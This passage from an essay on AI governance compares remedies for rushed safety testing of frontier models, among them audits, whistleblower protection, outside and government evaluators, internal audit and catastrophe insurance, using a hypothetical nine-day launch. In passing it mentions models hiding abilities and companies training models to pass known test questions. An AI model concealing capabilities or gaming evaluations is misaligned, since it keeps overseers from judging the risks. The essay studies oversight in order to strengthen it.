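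An annual audit also has its own timetable, so a rival's launch can't shorten it. But the auditor may not discover until spring that a company rushed its tests the previous summer, and by then the company may have replaced the model.

A bigger objection is that the audit mostly checks compliance with safety frameworks that the companies write themselves. An auditor could truthfully report that a company had kept all its promises even if those promises were weak. Boeing and the FAA similarly defended the 737 MAX by pointing to compliance. The law does make it harder to weaken a promise quietly, because a company must publish and justify any material change to its framework within 30 days.

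*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes giving auditors deep, secure access to confidential information so they can check companies' claims about safety and security and evaluate their systems and practices. It sets out four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit to continuous checking that should hold up even if someone tries to deceive the auditor. According to the paper, even the best outside assessments of AI today lack features that are standard in older industries.

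There may not be enough people to do this work. Many firms can check whether a security control is running, but far fewer can tell whether a model is hiding an ability. Illinois has some time to train auditors before 2028, but the accord's signatories have only until the end of December, so they will probably turn to the same few organisations. METR already works with two of the six signatories.

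### Assigning evaluators and pooling their pay

None of these arrangements copies the central feature of the Gujarat experiment. To copy it, AI companies would pay into a common fund, perhaps in proportion to their spending on computing. A separate body would assign evaluators at a fixed fee and pay another team to repeat some of the work. Anthropic has already said that a shared pool or governments should fund evaluators.

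Secure funding from a source other than the companies being evaluated would free external evaluators from the need to please a client. It would not address friendships within a small field. Evaluators would also need access to be useful, and a law or contract would have to require the company to provide it.

Companies could object that a randomly chosen evaluator may lack the right skills. The assigning body could address this by drawing from a shortlist for each subject, such as biology or computer security. Companies could also object that each new team with access to an unreleased model might leak it. Appointments lasting two or three years would limit the number of new teams. In a subject with only three qualified evaluators, a company would get the same one again a third of the time, but that does little harm if neither side can influence the draw.

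The assigning body would become a tempting target for lobbying. If the companies appointed its managers, they would only move the conflict of interest up one level.

### Getting a warning past managers

Incident reports and whistleblower protection are both meant to get information past management, but a company's own managers usually prepare the incident reports. The state therefore learns only what those managers have noticed and decided to classify as an incident. A shorter deadline, like the 72 hours in New York and Illinois, gets the reports to the state sooner but doesn't make them independent of management.

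A whistleblower can go around the managers. In the earlier example of a frightened tester, removing the fear helped the board much more than adding an evaluator did. California lets safety employees sue their company for retaliation and recover their lawyers' fees, according to Wilson Sonsini. In Illinois, large developers must run an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to the employee who reported a problem, and give directors a quarterly summary.

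The whistleblower protections in California's SB 53 cover reports to the state attorney general, to federal authorities, and to people inside the company with authority over the employee or the power to investigate. They don't cover reports to outside evaluators, a gap that matters after the dismissals at OpenAI. An employee who tells METR about a hidden problem would need to find protection elsewhere, although METR may be better able than a prosecutor to understand it.

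Companies reply that protecting every conversation with outsiders would expose trade secrets and might let disgruntled staff present a personal quarrel as a safety concern. Lawmakers could limit the protection to reports made to evaluators who have signed a confidentiality agreement with the company, since those evaluators can already see some of its secrets.

Quarterly summaries are too slow for some dangers. Only about six weeks passed between the first warning signs at OpenAI and the Hugging Face breach, so a summary could easily have reached the directors too late.

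### Outside tests in Europe

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models, in addition to doing their own tests.

The two main exceptions let a company skip the outside evaluation if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searches early and can't find a qualified evaluator. Without the second exception, a shortage of evaluators would stop releases. But evaluators will be hardest to find when several companies are launching at once, which is also when internal teams are most likely to rush, so race pressure could remove the safeguard when it is most needed.

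The code gives management less control over whether to invite an evaluator. The company still chooses the evaluator, so the code does less to reduce the evaluator's financial dependence on the company.

### Government evaluators

Government employees don't need a contract from an AI company, and its managers can't fire them. In May 2026, the US Commerce Department's testing centre signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that companies never released, according to The Next Web. Developers often remove a model's safeguards before testing so that the testers can see what it can do.

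The draft SAFE AI Act would go further and place government evaluators inside the companies. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. In early December 2026 it was still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

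Government testing is the only remedy here that could make one layer independent of the company's money, managers and launch date together. But an evaluator who works for an administration that wants AI to advance quickly may be no more willing to delay a launch than one who works for the company. On the day of the accord, Trump promised that he would "never stifle" AI's growth and described AI as a race with China that has no second place. The White House had earlier pushed out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher chosen to run the testing centre, after four days.

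Fixed terms and a duty to report to Congress would help. Even without them, a president's pressure won't always coincide with a company's deadline, because a government may want its industry to win without caring whether a particular model comes out in May or June.

Secrecy is a separate problem. In August 2026 the White House decided to show its framework for vetting models only to selected companies (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). Smaller AI companies objected (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026). Companies could train their models to pass a test if they knew its questions, which is a good reason to hide the questions but not to hide which dangers the tests cover, who runs them or what happens when a model fails.

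If every company relies on the government's tests, a flaw in those tests becomes a new common cause of failure. If six companies all use the same test, and it has a 10% chance of missing a certain danger, there is a 10% chance that all six miss it. If some of them used a second test that was equally good and failed independently, that chance would fall to 1%. Real tests miss some of the same dangers, so the benefit would be smaller.

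State laws could create a milder version of this problem. DLA Piper (2026) sees a national standard emerging from the three states' similar transparency rules. Common disclosure rules make companies easier to compare, and they do little harm as long as the companies and their evaluators can still use different tests.

### Internal audit

An internal audit team could start work without any new law. It would end the board's dependence on what managers choose to report, which was the main weakness of OpenAI's board before the 2023 crisis. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) lists three kinds of risk such a team might examine: model risks, such as unreliable tests; risks in the surrounding systems, such as gaps in monitoring; and governance risks, such as a launch procedure that managers can override.

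The six signatories of the accord may already be building something close to internal audit. Their new internal teams are supposed to check whether the controls work and send their reports to the board committee. Whether such a team counts as internal audit depends on who hires its leader. If the executive in charge of research does, the team is part of management.

Schuett cites several studies of the difficulty internal auditors have in becoming or remaining independent of senior managers. The usual solution is for the board to appoint the chief auditor, set the auditor's pay and approve any dismissal. Paying auditors in cash rather than shares would also keep them from losing money if a delay made the company's share price fall.

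Companies could assign audits to their own employees, an outside firm, or a chief auditor on staff who brings in specialists. The last option seems best for AI because an employee knows which meetings matter and whom to ask, while the specialists can supply skills too scarce for every company to hire.

None of this helps if directors ignore the auditors. British banks had internal auditors in 2008, and a board as eager to launch as its managers are could choose not to act on a good report.

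### Insurance

Mandatory insurance tries to change what a rushed decision costs. Suppose an AI model has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage, and its developer could pay at most $20 billion before going bankrupt. The developer's expected loss is $200 million a year, although the expected damage is $1 billion. A safety measure that halves the risk would save the developer $100 million and everybody together $500 million. If it costs $300 million, the developer won't pay for it voluntarily. An insurer that had to cover the full damage would charge for the full risk, and then the measure would be worth buying. (All these numbers are invented.)

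Trout calls the first situation judgment-proofness. Insurance can correct it but also makes customers less careful, because the insurer pays for their accidents. Insurance therefore reduces harm only if the insurer does enough to counteract this, for example by inspecting the company, charging more for risky behaviour or refusing cover. Insurers have sometimes done these things, but they have also underpriced risks to win customers and encouraged box-ticking.

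Trout therefore recommends requiring insurance only for catastrophes, not for routine claims. The best insurer would be a single specialised one, ideally a mutual, which its customers own. Companies couldn't meet the requirement by insuring themselves through a subsidiary. In a mutual, an accident at one AI company would raise costs for its rivals, so each would have a reason to want the others to be careful. This would work against the pressure to race, which few of the other remedies address.

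A single insurer would also be a single point of failure. If it underestimated a danger, every company would spend too little on guarding against it. Insurers have few AI disasters to learn from, although Trout points to cases in which they priced other catastrophic risks, such as nuclear accidents and terrorism. The industry's limited money is a harder problem, because few insurers could pay out $100 billion and none could pay out after a disaster that ended civilisation.

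### A launch with nine days of testing

According to press accounts, OpenAI launched GPT-4o after at most nine days of safety testing. The launch illustrates how the remedies might work under a deadline. Nothing suggests the model was catastrophically dangerous, but suppose it had a dangerous hacking ability that would have taken three weeks to find, and one tester suspected it. The table shows who could have objected if each remedy had been in place.

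| Remedy | What it would have changed | Could someone have objected in time? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Annual audit | An auditor would have worked to a separate timetable | No; the audit might have criticised the hurry months later |
| Incident reports | Nothing, since no incident had occurred | No |
| Whistleblower protection | The tester would have had less to fear from managers | Perhaps, if a suspicion was enough to qualify for protection |
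| Outside evaluation on European lines | An evaluator would have had to see the model | Perhaps, but after equally hurried tests |
| Assigned and pooled funding | The evaluator would not have needed repeat business | Yes, if it had access to the model, but it could only advise |
| Government evaluators with power to block a release | Neither the company's money nor its launch date would have bound them | Yes |
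| Internal audit reporting to directors | The board would have known how short the tests were | Yes, if the directors were willing to delay |
| Mandatory insurance | A hurried launch might have cost more | Perhaps, if the policy set a minimum for testing |

Internal audit would probably have acted fastest, because an auditor doesn't need to find the hacking ability to notice that a three-week test has run for only nine days. Directors who had the power to delay and whom investors couldn't vote out could then have asked for the other twelve days. Government evaluators would have had a stronger position but a harder job, because they would have had to find the danger themselves or persuade their superiors that the tests were too short.

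Several remedies work better in pairs. Assigned funding makes an evaluator more willing to object, and a committee of directors can order a delay in response to the objection. Whistleblower protection lets the tester tell an internal auditor what to look for. In the earlier worked example, shielding one layer cut joint failures by about four fifths, so a company wouldn't need all eight remedies to gain a lot.

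Most of these measures, however, don't address the launch date. A simpler rule would forbid release until a fixed number of days after the evaluators receive the finished model. A company could then respond to a rival's announcement by marketing its model earlier, but not by shortening the tests. Companies would object that a minor update doesn't need three weeks of testing, and they would often be right. The rule would need an exemption for small changes, and someone other than the launch managers would have to decide what counts as small.
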